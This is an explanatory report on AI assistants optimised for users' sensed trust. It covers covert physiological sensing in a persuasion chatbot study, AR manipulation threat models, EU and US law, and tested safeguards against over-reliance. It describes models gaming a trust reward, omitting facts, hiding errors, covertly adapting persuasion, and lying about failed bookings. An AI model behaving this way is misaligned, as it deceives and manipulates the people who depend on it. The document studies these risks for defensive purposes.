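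A serious counterargument is that involuntary signs of confusion could expose bad explanations that ratings miss. People say an explanation was clear when it was not, to be polite, or give four stars to get rid of a pop-up. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes brain blood flow as feedback partly because it does not depend on what people choose to report.

The argument holds if the sensor can tell confusion from effort or surprise, and if the person can notice the problem. The second condition often fails. The simulated customers whose bookings had not gone through could not see that the tool had failed, so an EEG cap on real customers in their position would have detected no error response while the assistant lied to them. The image-generation study could not test the argument because Zhang and colleagues discarded trials in which people changed their rating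 on a second look. People had mixed feelings in those trials, so a brain signal might have added information that the ratings missed.

Much also depends on how developers use the confusion they detect. The signal improves the assistant if they use it to choose which explanations to rewrite, then score the rewrites by asking users questions about the content. But if developers reward the model for eliminating confusion, leaving out a confusing fact, such as the date on the kidney test, works as well as explaining it.

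The other defence of trust as a reward is that it corrects itself over time, because people stop trusting a machine that keeps being wrong. The invented example allows a rough test. Each confident answer gains 5 points of sensed trust over a hedged one, and one dose in five is wrong. Let *d* be the share of wrong doses that the nurse later discovers, and *L* the extra trust she loses, added up over all later readings, when the mistaken answer had sounded sure of itself. Confidence stops being worthwhile for the model when

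0.2 × *d* × *L* > 5.

If she discovers every error, *L* has to exceed 25 points, which would happen if her reading were 5 points lower after each of the next six answers. That seems quite possible. If she discovers one error in ten, *L* has to exceed 250 points, which would require the same 5-point drop after more than 50 answers.

A reward based on long-run trust penalizes errors that users discover quickly and can trace to the assistant, such as a wrong route or a program that crashes. The penalty is weak when errors surface late or never, as with much medical and personal advice. It also depends on developers measuring trust over the long run, because a reward measured a minute after each answer misses any trust lost later.

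A longer horizon adds a risk, because the model can then gain by making errors harder to discover, which lowers *d*. It is not known whether training would produce this strategy. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two, but their training was unstable at that length, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

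## What happens when the sensing is hidden from the user?

In the one experiment that has tested this, people found a chatbot more persuasive when it was secretly receiving data on their pulse and pupils. The signals were given to an already trained language model as input, not used as a reward to train it. The chatbot got new readings after each of its messages, which completed the feedback loop, but its task was to change people's opinions, and nobody measured trust. European law now requires companies to tell people about some kinds of bodily sensing, but it is unclear whether this includes sensing trust.

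### A chatbot that reads its opponent

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in virtual reality. Participants first rated their agreement with 20 statements about subjects such as AI ethics, education and the cost of living, from 1 to 7. Each then chose four topics they had a clear view on. In four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, the chatbot argued the opposite side in replies of at most two sentences. After each conversation, participants rated the statement again and rated how persuasive the chatbot had been, also from 1 to 7.

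The headset has a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measure the pupils, so nothing visible changed when the researchers turned the sensing on. With sensing on, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. The researchers also instructed it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. With sensing off, they removed both the data and these instructions.

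Participants had one conversation of each kind before they knew about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had another of each kind. In one of the later conversations, participants therefore believed that the chatbot was reading these signals when it received none.

| | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness before disclosure | 3.75 | 2.33 |
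| Persuasiveness after disclosure | about 2.2 | about 1.9 |
| Conversations that moved opinion towards the chatbot | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Conversations that moved opinion away from it | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
| Average share of replies with a question mark | 67.9% | 91.9% |

The two approximate figures follow from other averages in the paper. Before disclosure, sensing raised perceived persuasiveness by 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Sensing also moved opinions 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07), averaged over all conversations that did not start from a neutral rating. The true effect could therefore be close to zero or about a full point. The researchers measured opinions only straight after each conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

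### Was it the pulse or the prompt?

The comparison changed both the signals and the instruction to use them, and a chatbot told to consider its opponent's feelings might argue better even without the signals. Wei and colleagues have some evidence against this from a preliminary test. They generated replies to 63 remarks with and without the signals and the instruction. Four judges, who did not know which replies were which, looked for signs that the chatbot had adapted to the speaker's emotion. They saw such signs in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both the signals and the instruction, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and 2.8% when it had only the signals.

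So the instruction had little visible effect without readings, but the readings may not have needed to be true. A model told that a user's heart rate has been unusually variable can write a reply suited to an agitated person, even if the reading came from someone else. Neither the preliminary test nor the main experiment included false signals. The yoked EEG experiments had this kind of control, and in several of them the apparent benefit of sensing shrank or disappeared. Researchers could easily add it here by giving the model another participant's readings. If the replies were equally persuasive, the effect would come from the prompt, and a company could produce it without a sensor.

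Another possible explanation for the higher ratings is the chatbot's style. In the conversation logs, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more flat statements when sensing was on, and conversations were 0.77 turns shorter on average. This resembles the nurse's assistant repeating its advice more firmly when her pulse rises. Wei and colleagues do not know whether the style caused the higher ratings, but they could test this by telling a chatbot without sensing to ask fewer questions.

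Even if the readings did help, the experiment would provide little evidence about trust, because people can find a salesman persuasive without trusting him. The topics were also matters of opinion, so the researchers could not check whether participants accepted good arguments and rejected bad ones. Each conversation was also about a different topic. It is hard to guess how a current model would change the result, because it might use the signals more skilfully or argue so well without them that they would add less.

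Participants knew that the chatbot was trying to change their minds, so it was not manipulating them under the definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which requires a hidden objective. But they did not know how it chose its words, which makes the influence partly covert in Carroll and colleagues' sense. A nurse would usually be worse off than these participants because she would expect her assistant to inform her, not to try to win an argument.

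### After people find out

Once participants knew about the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Disclosure always came halfway through, so boredom or tiredness may have contributed. But ratings adjusted for sensing dropped suddenly, from averages of 2.84 and 3.24 in the first two conversations to 1.96 and 2.12 in the last two, which fits disclosure better than fatigue. Anything else that changed at the halfway point would produce the same pattern. Ratings without sensing were also near the bottom of the scale from the start and had less room to fall, which may partly explain why the advantage shrank.

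How much participants' attitudes shifted did not clearly change after they were told about the sensing. Knowing about it may have made them think less of the chatbot without making their attitudes harder to change, or 24 people may have been too few to reveal a difference. To separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of conversation order, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about the sensing at the start.

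The Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory from consumer research, holds that people reinterpret a message once they recognise the tactic behind it, but their behaviour may change less than their opinion. Wei and colleagues cite several studies in which disclosing that AI was involved changed people's opinion of the content more readily than what they chose or shared. In one, labels on synthetic social-media posts affected what people believed about AI's role but hardly affected how they engaged with the posts. If disclosing bodily sensing has the same effect, a user who has read the notice will like the assistant less and still be influenced by it.

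A notice that made the nurse doubt every dose equally would not calibrate her reliance either. To help her tell right doses from wrong ones, the assistant would have to show when and how her pulse had affected its advice. The disclosure in the experiment did not do this. One participant said of the chatbot's use of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

Wei and colleagues make three proposals in response, none of which they tested:

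- **A live indicator** would show whenever bodily data are available to the assistant and whenever it uses them to adapt a reply. It should describe the flow of data and not display an uncertain guess such as "you seem doubtful".
- **A non-sensed mode** would let people turn the adaptation off at any time and keep the service. It would have to remove the instructions as well as the signals, since a model told to respond to emotion may continue to do so without data.
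- **An audit log** would record which signals the model received, when it received them, and which instructions were active.

The indicator is the easiest to build but may help the user least, because it would show the nurse that her pulse had affected an answer but not what the answer would otherwise have been. The log could be more useful if it also stored the replies. Her hospital could then compare replies that recommended the same dose at high and low pulse readings, and see whether the assistant tended to leave out the date of the kidney test when her pulse rose. The non-sensed mode would also provide a comparison, although the users who choose it may differ from those who don't.

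### A thermostat for people

Glasses that add images to the wearer's surroundings could do much more than the chatbot, which could only talk. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) uses control theory, the mathematics of feedback systems, to describe such glasses. In this account, the glasses act on the wearer as a thermostat acts on a room. They influence the wearer, detect the reaction, adjust their tactics and repeat, and their target is an outcome a sponsor has paid for, such as the sale of a car.

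Suppose a man wearing such glasses is sitting in a café. While he looks away, the system adds a lifelike couple at the next table, who start discussing the car they have just bought. They say more about the engine if his gaze and pupils show interest when they mention it, and they drop the sound system if his attention drifts when they praise it. He thinks he is overhearing strangers and does not know that the system is adjusting their conversation to his body's reactions.

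Rosenberg emphasises how unequal this exchange is. The system can read the wearer's face and pulse, but the wearer sees only made-up expressions on its characters' faces. The platform can also keep a record of which tactics worked on him, even though each character seems new to him. Rosenberg proposes banning real-time feedback loops in which AI agents try to optimize their persuasive effect on a person.

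The chapter contains no experiment, and its suggestion that such a loop could be the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed goes far beyond the evidence. A thermostat works because it measures the temperature that the heater changes. The glasses would measure attention and arousal, but the sponsor wants a sale, and the man's pupils might widen because the couple annoy him. This mismatch would limit the system less if it could learn from thousands of wearers' purchases which reactions precede a sale, since it would not need to know what those reactions meant. Wei and colleagues' chatbot went through the same steps on a small scale, but their results do not show that its use of the readings was what persuaded people.

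Rosenberg's ban would still allow some useful feedback loops, such as a tutor that slows down when a pupil looks confused. The nurse's assistant is harder to classify. Its developer might say that the assistant raises her trust only so that she accepts correct doses, but it would still be optimizing persuasion, and a regulator would need to examine the reward to know whether it depended on the doses being correct.

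### How much does tailoring help?

Researchers have also tested whether personal details such as age and politics help a machine persuade people, using far larger groups than the studies of pulse. Wei and colleagues cite two studies led by Kobi Hackenburg, which found that tailoring political messages to individuals added little compared with strong generic messages. In the first, from 2024, GPT-4 wrote messages for more than 8,000 people, and those based on personal details were not reliably more persuasive than the rest. The second, from 2025, involved nearly 77,000 people and found that training models to persuade and changing how they were prompted made a larger difference than personalization. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

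The evidence is mixed. Wei and colleagues also cite work in which messages matched to people's personality or values did better than generic ones, and a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic information about its opponent.

Live sensing also differs from profiling because a bodily signal could show how someone reacted to the last argument, while their age and party don't change during a conversation. The political studies therefore don't rule out an effect of live sensing, but they are a reason to expect a modest one. Small experiments that find a statistically significant effect tend to overestimate it, so a repeat of the chatbot experiment with several hundred people would probably find a smaller effect.

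A gain in trust may not change what people do. Two recent studies looked at chatbots that discussed charitable giving. Emotional language and an expressed personality changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how much empathy they felt, but did not consistently change what they decided to give.

### What European law bans

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if a technique both materially influences people's behaviour and causes significant harm. Under the Act, the technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The harm may be likely rather than actual, and may fall on someone else.

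Moving a student's opinion on AI art by half a point would hardly count as serious harm, but a wrong antibiotic dose could. A prosecutor would still have to show that the nurse would have caught the error if the assistant had not adapted its wording to her pulse. It is also unclear whether the Act covers this technique, because the nurse consciously hears every word and is unaware only of why the assistant chose it. If the assistant learned firm wording from a reward, without anyone intending this, its maker could deny that the technique was "purposefully" manipulative. However, the Act covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective.

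Article 5(1)(f) separately bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This could affect the nurse's assistant more directly, because she uses it at work. A hospital might claim the safety exception for a system designed to reduce dosing errors, but it would have more difficulty doing so for one designed to make staff trust the software.

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act but left them unchanged. It added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Further changes seem unlikely soon. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says that most of the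 member states consulted saw no need to revise the list of banned practices, partly because they had little experience of applying it. According to the same report, the rules on enforcing the bans would begin to apply on 2 August 2026. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any action under them.

### What people have a right to know

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use an emotion recognition system have had to inform the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the current text of this rule, requires them to do so clearly and no later than the first exposure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

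According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article requires an organisation to disclose only that the system is operating, not what it is for. The experimenter gave Wei and colleagues' participants similar information, and they then struggled to tell what the chatbot was doing with their signals. EU data-protection law separately requires companies to state why they process personal data. A hospital that followed both laws would still not have to mark which replies had changed because of the nurse's pulse.

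The duty also falls on the "deployer", which the Act defines as anyone who uses the system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The hospital is a deployer. If the nurse bought the same assistant for personal use at home, she would not be one, and her protection would depend on whether the company running the service counted as one.

The Act classes any emotion recognition it does not ban as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logs, which would provide part of the audit trail that Wei and colleagues want. They must also design each system so that its human overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The July amendment postponed these duties for emotion recognition to 2 December 2027. If the dosing assistant counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028.

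### Is trust an emotion?

Most of these protections depend on how the Act defines an emotion recognition system. The European Commission's *Article 3* describes it as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Pulse and pupil size count as biometric data because the Act includes physiological characteristics, even when they don't identify anyone. An assistant that estimated trust only from how often people took its advice, as most of the robot planners did, might fall outside the definition.

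It is harder to say whether trust fits the first half. *Recital 18*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists emotions including anger, surprise, contempt and satisfaction. The list omits trust, but the words "such as" leave it open. The note excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so detecting that a driver is tired does not count as recognising emotion. Trust in Lee and See's sense is partly a feeling and partly a judgement about the machine, but software that interprets a jump in the nurse's pulse as doubt is designed to detect a feeling.

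Trust might also count as an intention, since an assistant would measure it largely to predict whether the user is about to accept its advice. In that case the duty to inform would apply, but the workplace ban would not, because it mentions only emotions.

| If inferred trust is | Ban at work and in education | Duty to inform | High-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emotion | Yes, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes | Yes, if not banned |
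| Only an intention | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | Not on this ground |

The Act does not specify which row is right. A cautious developer would assume the first, because if a system reads arousal and labels it "doubt", a court could easily call that an emotion. A developer who wanted to avoid the rules might describe the same reading as workload or fatigue.

A language model trained on pulse data would be a harder case. In the chatbot experiment, the model was prompted to infer the person's state, so inference was clearly part of its purpose. A model rewarded for sensed trust might learn which words to use after which pulse patterns without producing a label such as "doubtful". The definition covers systems whose purpose is to infer emotions, so the maker could argue that it doesn't cover a model that only chooses words. The manipulation ban applies whether or not the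 system infers anything, but only where there is significant harm.

### Neural data in the United States

Several American states have added brain and nerve data to their privacy laws. These laws restrict what companies may do with the data but do not specifically address persuasion. Colorado and California were the first, in 2024, to add neural data to the sensitive information that their general privacy acts protect. Montana extended its genetic privacy law to neural data in 2025, and Connecticut's amendment took effect in July 2026.

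All four laws cover EEG more clearly than other signals, though Colorado's appears to cover neural data only when a company uses them, or intends to, to identify someone. The signals in the chatbot experiment have much weaker protection. California excludes information inferred from non-neural data, which may rule out a trust estimate based on pulse. Connecticut covers only data about the central nervous system, meaning the brain and spinal cord. Montana excludes the downstream physical effects of nerve activity and lists pupil dilation as an example. A company could therefore avoid much of this legislation by replacing an EEG cap with a watch or a camera, although health-privacy laws might still apply.

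Companies in Colorado and Connecticut generally need consent before they process sensitive data, while Californians can ask a business to limit how it uses theirs. Colorado's and Connecticut's privacy acts don't cover people acting as employees, so they would not protect a nurse on shift there even if her assistant measured her brain activity directly.

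## Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Changes to the assistant might help a nurse catch a wrong dose, but a notice that her watch reads her pulse does not. The change with the strongest evidence is making people think about a problem before they see the machine's answer. The next strongest is warning them when they seem to rely on it too much. Researchers have also tested displays of the machine's confidence, with weaker results. Almost all of this evidence comes from machines that do not sense the body. A NASA training study used EEG, but to measure engagement, not trust.

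### Warnings when reliance looks too high

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested warnings that appear only when a person's choices suggest over-trust. Their program compares the person's and the machine's chances of doing a task correctly, and counts it as over-trust if the person hands over the task when the machine's chance is lower. It does not estimate what the person feels.

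Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time before a thunderstorm began and 50% of the time afterward. People who inspected the pictures themselves during the storm were right about 88% of the time. Everyone could see an indicator of the drone's current reliability. Four of the five groups also received a cue when they kept choosing automatic inspection in the storm.

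The most effective cue was a written message, "This choice might not be a good idea." People who saw it inspected 63% of the later checkpoints by hand, compared with 22% for people without a cue. A warning triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone with eyes led to rates of 37% to 42%, not reliably higher than with no cue. The reliability indicator did little by itself, since the rate in the group without cues rose only from 15% before the storm to 22%.

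Correct inspections rose from 60% without a cue to 72% with the written message, but the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant. The gain is close to what the change in behaviour predicts. Someone who inspects 22% of checkpoints by hand at 88% accuracy, and leaves the rest to a machine that is right half the time, should be right 58% of the time. Inspecting 63% by hand should raise that to 74%. The comparison covered only six checkpoints per person, so it could easily have missed a real gain of this size.

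The experiment has other weaknesses. Okamura and Yamada analysed 116 of their 194 participants, because the other 78 steered the drone off course and did not finish in time. The program also had exact information about when the drone was unreliable, because the researchers had set its reliability themselves. The written message was close to an instruction about which button to press, so some people may have transferred their trust from the drone to the warning. Researchers could check this by making some warnings wrong.

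Later designs try to choose more carefully when to show a cue, partly because having to monitor constant information may increase people's workload. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one system that also gives cues for under-trust, and another, Pred-RC, that predicts how a cue would affect a person's reliance before deciding whether to show it. In the closest test with a language model, Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant timed its explanations based on users' trust ratings.

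A bodily sensor could in principle trigger such cues, but nobody has tested this. Most alarms from a sensor like Purdue's would be false, so a message like "This kidney test is three weeks old" would be safer than "This choice might not be a good idea."

### Showing how likely the machine is to be wrong

A confidence display gives people a number to weigh, but they may not know how to use it. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, had 60 students steer a swarm of simulated drones while an automatic detector searched the drones' pictures for intruders. Students who wanted to check the pictures had to leave the steering display briefly. Each student received one of three descriptions of the same detector. The table gives the results for the detector's less reliable setting.

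| What students learned about the detector | Figures | Trust, out of 100 | Silences left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it is right overall | 74% | 53 | 47% |
| How often an alarm is real, and how often silence means safety | 54% and 92% | 53 | 84% |
| How often an intruder triggers an alarm, and how often a safe scene does not | 87% and 69% | 59 | 38% |

The second description tells students what they need to know, which is how likely it is that there is no intruder when the detector is silent. To work out that likelihood from the third description, students had to combine it with the share of scenes that contain an intruder, which people find difficult. Students given the third description had the lowest combined scores for steering and detection, mainly because they left the steering display too often. For the nurse, "92% of doses recommended from tests this old prove correct"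 would be more useful than "the assistant identifies 87% of patients who need a lower dose".

Students could not tell which of the detector's silences were wrong, so their best policy would be to check all of them or none, depending on how much effort a check took. Du and colleagues instead treat leaving 92% of silences unchecked as close to ideal, because 92% were correct. Every student also received some description of the detector's accuracy, so the experiment can show which accuracy figure to display but not whether displaying one is better than displaying none.

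Language models' stated confidence is often too high, which adds another difficulty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading over doubtful words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

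| Uncertainty display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 45% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 48% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 43% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly improved people's final decisions or their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scoring each reasoning step made them check less. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have felt able to judge the answer from the scores alone. The researchers note that such scores often stay high when the model is wrong. Relying on them would be reasonable if they were accurate, and a newer model with better scores might do more good.

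*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, but it measured impressions rather than decisions. Its 5,151 American participants each saw a single chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without confidence labels or sources. The wrong medical answer recommended starting labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Across all three subjects, participants rated wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and right answers 3.78. The type of label had a small effect on trust, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, though a nurse usually has to decide before learning that.

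Users also disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, some of whom took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that matched its source. One person assumed that a highly confident chatbot had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Even accurate confidence scores may therefore mislead users. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) stresses the need to measure how they affect people's behaviour.

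### When explanations help

Even if a bare number is hard to use, an explanation may not be better. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites studies in which explanations made people rely more on language models, and one in which people noticed inconsistent answers more readily than incorrect ones. A fluent explanation of a wrong dose could therefore make the nurse more likely to accept that dose.

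*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting users from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The date on the kidney test meets this condition because the nurse can read it at a glance. A page of pharmacology takes too much effort to check, and she may see its length as a sign of competence. Akash and colleagues cite research in which more transparency raised both trust and workload, and they warn that too much detail can distract people from what matters. A busy nurse could trust the assistant more while reading less of what it shows her.

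### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's suggestions and make people work on the problem themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained its choice. The researchers made the AI fail to recognise the right ingredient in three of the twelve scored questions in each block.

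In one design, people chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The researchers compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of which also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain.

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the explanation immediately. They followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the other group. But people who worked without AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the forcing steps undid only part of the harm from the wrong suggestions.

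The forcing steps did not improve accuracy across all questions. People were right 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The steps therefore seem to have protected people better against bad advice but made them benefit less from good advice, which could be acceptable for antibiotic doses.

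People also found the forcing designs more complex, and they handled the AI's errors best in the designs they liked and trusted least. Both halves of the sample became better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the half who said they enjoyed demanding thinking became significantly better at choosing the complete replacement. That half also trusted the forcing designs less.

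*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) later extended the method to language models. In the experiment, 214 people used AI for writing tasks in which the model first showed a plan. Before reviewing the draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a safeguard by popularity. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that combining the two kinds of question may be ineffective or harmful.

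Forcing steps do not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. It also reports no known test of forcing steps against manipulation in a long chatbot conversation, a situation closer to the danger from an assistant rewarded for trust.

A forcing step could require the nurse to enter the dose she would give, or the date of the latest kidney test, before she sees the recommendation. A 30-second wait before each recommendation would add 20 minutes to a shift with 40 recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest steps for cases where they are likely to improve the decision, and predicting those cases from the AI's uncertainty and how much the user enjoys demanding thought. A trust sensor might improve that prediction, but it would first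 have to do better than the assistant's own uncertainty.

### Leaving the user in charge

An assistant could also let its user decide when it adapts. If a nurse had to press a button to get more explanation or reassurance, the assistant could not learn to reassure her whenever her pulse rose, and a false sensor alarm would not change its behavior. But she would have to notice that she needs help, and someone who completely trusts a wrong dose sees no reason to press the button.

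No known experiment has compared user-controlled with automatic adaptation in a machine that gives advice. The closest evidence is the small Tetris study and Bailey and colleagues' indirect comparison of an automation button with an EEG loop.

In the meal study, one of the three forcing designs hid the advice until people asked for it. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the other two, which suggests that people can have some control over when they see advice without losing the benefit. An assistant that instead displayed the dose and hid the kidney test behind a button would give the nurse just as much control, but would make it easier for her to accept the dose without checking.

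People also ask for information for reasons other than doubt. In the drone experiment by Du and colleagues, students checked the pictures more often than the detector's alarms warranted, and some said they did so because steering was boring. A nurse on a busy ward would probably check too rarely. As a compromise, she could set rules in advance, such as always showing the date of any test more than a week old. Such a rule works even when she is busy or overconfident, and needs no sensor.

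### Training users to regulate themselves

In *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques*, NASA researchers Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001) tried teaching people to control the state that the machine was measuring. They used the EEG engagement index to divide engagement into six levels, from far below a person's resting average to far above it. Participants did the same kind of joystick tracking as in the earlier NASA experiments. The program made the task harder at the lowest level, took over at the highest, and left people with an easy version at the levels in between.

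Six students trained for two half-hour sessions. In the first, they saw their engagement level on the screen and tried to keep it near the middle. In the second, a tone prompted them to guess their level before the program showed it, and all of them learned to guess correctly at least 70% of the time. Another six received false feedback, and a third group of six received none. A week later, everyone did the task for 30 minutes without feedback.

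The trained group had an average tracking error of 2.03, compared with 7.77 after false feedback and 6.62 after no feedback. They rated their workload at 38, while the other groups rated theirs at 59 and 67. The program also changed the task about 19 times for the trained group and 40 times for each of the others. All three groups spent similar amounts of time on the hard, easy and automatic versions, so easier work does not explain the difference.

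These effects are large, but the trained students also saw accurate scores for their tracking, which could have improved it without any change in self-control. The false-feedback group saw distorted scores, which may have hindered its learning. The groups did not differ significantly in a five-minute practice just before the test, which counts against the scores as an explanation, but with six people in each group, a real difference could have gone undetected.

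In interviews afterwards, people in the two untrained groups said they had not understood when or why the task changed, or how to influence it. Training could therefore help users understand an adaptive machine. The study provides less evidence about over-reliance. Prinzel and colleagues planted one automation failure 22 minutes into the final session, but their report gives no results for how people handled it.

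The guessing exercise is more promising than training people to hold a middle level of trust, since trust has no single right level. Without needing electrodes, nurses could look at a recommendation, estimate the chance that it is right, and then learn whether it was. Over many cases, this might teach them which kinds of advice to doubt.

### Testing with planted errors

Developers have to test people with advice that is sometimes wrong to find out whether any of these safeguards works. Trust ratings cannot replace such a test. In the drone experiment, the students who relied least on the less reliable detector gave the highest average trust rating, although the differences in trust were not statistically significant. In the meal study, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to replace, but not significantly more likely to follow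 its right ones.

Asking people whether their trust is appropriate does not solve the problem either. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* relies on people's own judgement of whether their trust was appropriate, and acknowledges that this is not a direct measure of calibration. Anna, the invented user who accepted right and wrong advice equally often, could sincerely have rated her trust as fully appropriate.

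Suppose a hospital compares its old dosing assistant with a new version trained to raise sensed trust. With each version, 50 nurses each handle 40 simulated cases. In eight of those cases, the assistant's recommendation contains a planted error, such as a dose based on an outdated kidney test. That gives 1,600 correct recommendations and 400 wrong ones per version.

| | Old version | New version |
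|---|---|---|
| Average sensed trust, out of 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Correct doses accepted | 1,392 (87%) | 1,520 (95%) |
| Wrong doses rejected | 220 (55%) | 100 (25%) |
| Right final decisions | 1,612 (80.6%) | 1,620 (81.0%) |

The new version passes a test based on trust because average trust now equals the assistant's 80% accuracy. Nurses also make slightly more correct decisions, but they accept 300 wrong doses instead of 180. A hospital that required nurses to reject at least 50% of wrong doses would refuse to release it.

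Nurses might simply have become more willing to accept any advice, or they might have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted).

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Anna accepts 80% of both correct and wrong advice, so her d′ is 0. Ben accepts 95% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, so his is about 2.5. In the hospital's test, d′ falls from 1.25 to 0.97, which means the nurses became worse at telling right doses from wrong ones. The hospital still needs both rates because d′ does not reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does.

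The number of planted errors also affects how precise the measured rejection rate is. With 20 wrong doses in the whole test, a measured rate of 50% would be uncertain by about 22 percentage points in either direction. With 400, the uncertainty would be about 5 points, or somewhat more because answers from the same nurse tend to be alike.

The test includes far more errors than nurses would see on the ward, where the assistant might be wrong in only 2% of cases. The hospital can adjust by applying the acceptance and rejection rates measured in the test to the ward's actual error rate. Over 10,000 recommendations, nurses using the new version would accept 150 wrong doses instead of 90, but would reject 784 fewer correct ones. The new version is therefore better only if accepting one more wrong dose does less harm than about 13 needless rechecks.

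Even this adjustment may be too optimistic, because people who meet many errors in a test will probably be more watchful than they would be at work. The hospital could spread a few planted errors over several weeks of simulated shifts. It should also include a yoked group to find out whether the sensor adds anything.

### The safeguards ranked

The table ranks safeguards, including several from earlier sections, by how well experiments support using them against the risk named. None of the experiments involved an assistant that sensed trust from the body and adapted to it. A low rank often means that nobody has tested the safeguard properly. Safeguards that are easy to add, such as an off switch, may be worth including even if they rank low.

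| Rank | Safeguard | Risk it addresses | Main evidence | Bodily sensing or language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking before seeing advice | Accepting wrong advice without examining it | Helped in tests with 199 and 214 people, but failed in one with 373 | Language model in one test |
| 2 | Warnings or explanations when trust looks wrong | Trust that does not follow changes in reliability | Changed behaviour among 116 people; a related test with 60 improved both rates | Language model in the related test |
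| 3 | Confidence displays | Not knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong | The choice of figure mattered for 60 people; no gain in accuracy for 192 | Language model |
| 4 | Self-regulation training | Lapses in engagement | Large effects, but only 18 people | EEG |
| 5 | Telling users about the sensing | Covert influence | 24 people found the chatbot less persuasive, with no clear change in how far their opinions moved | Both |
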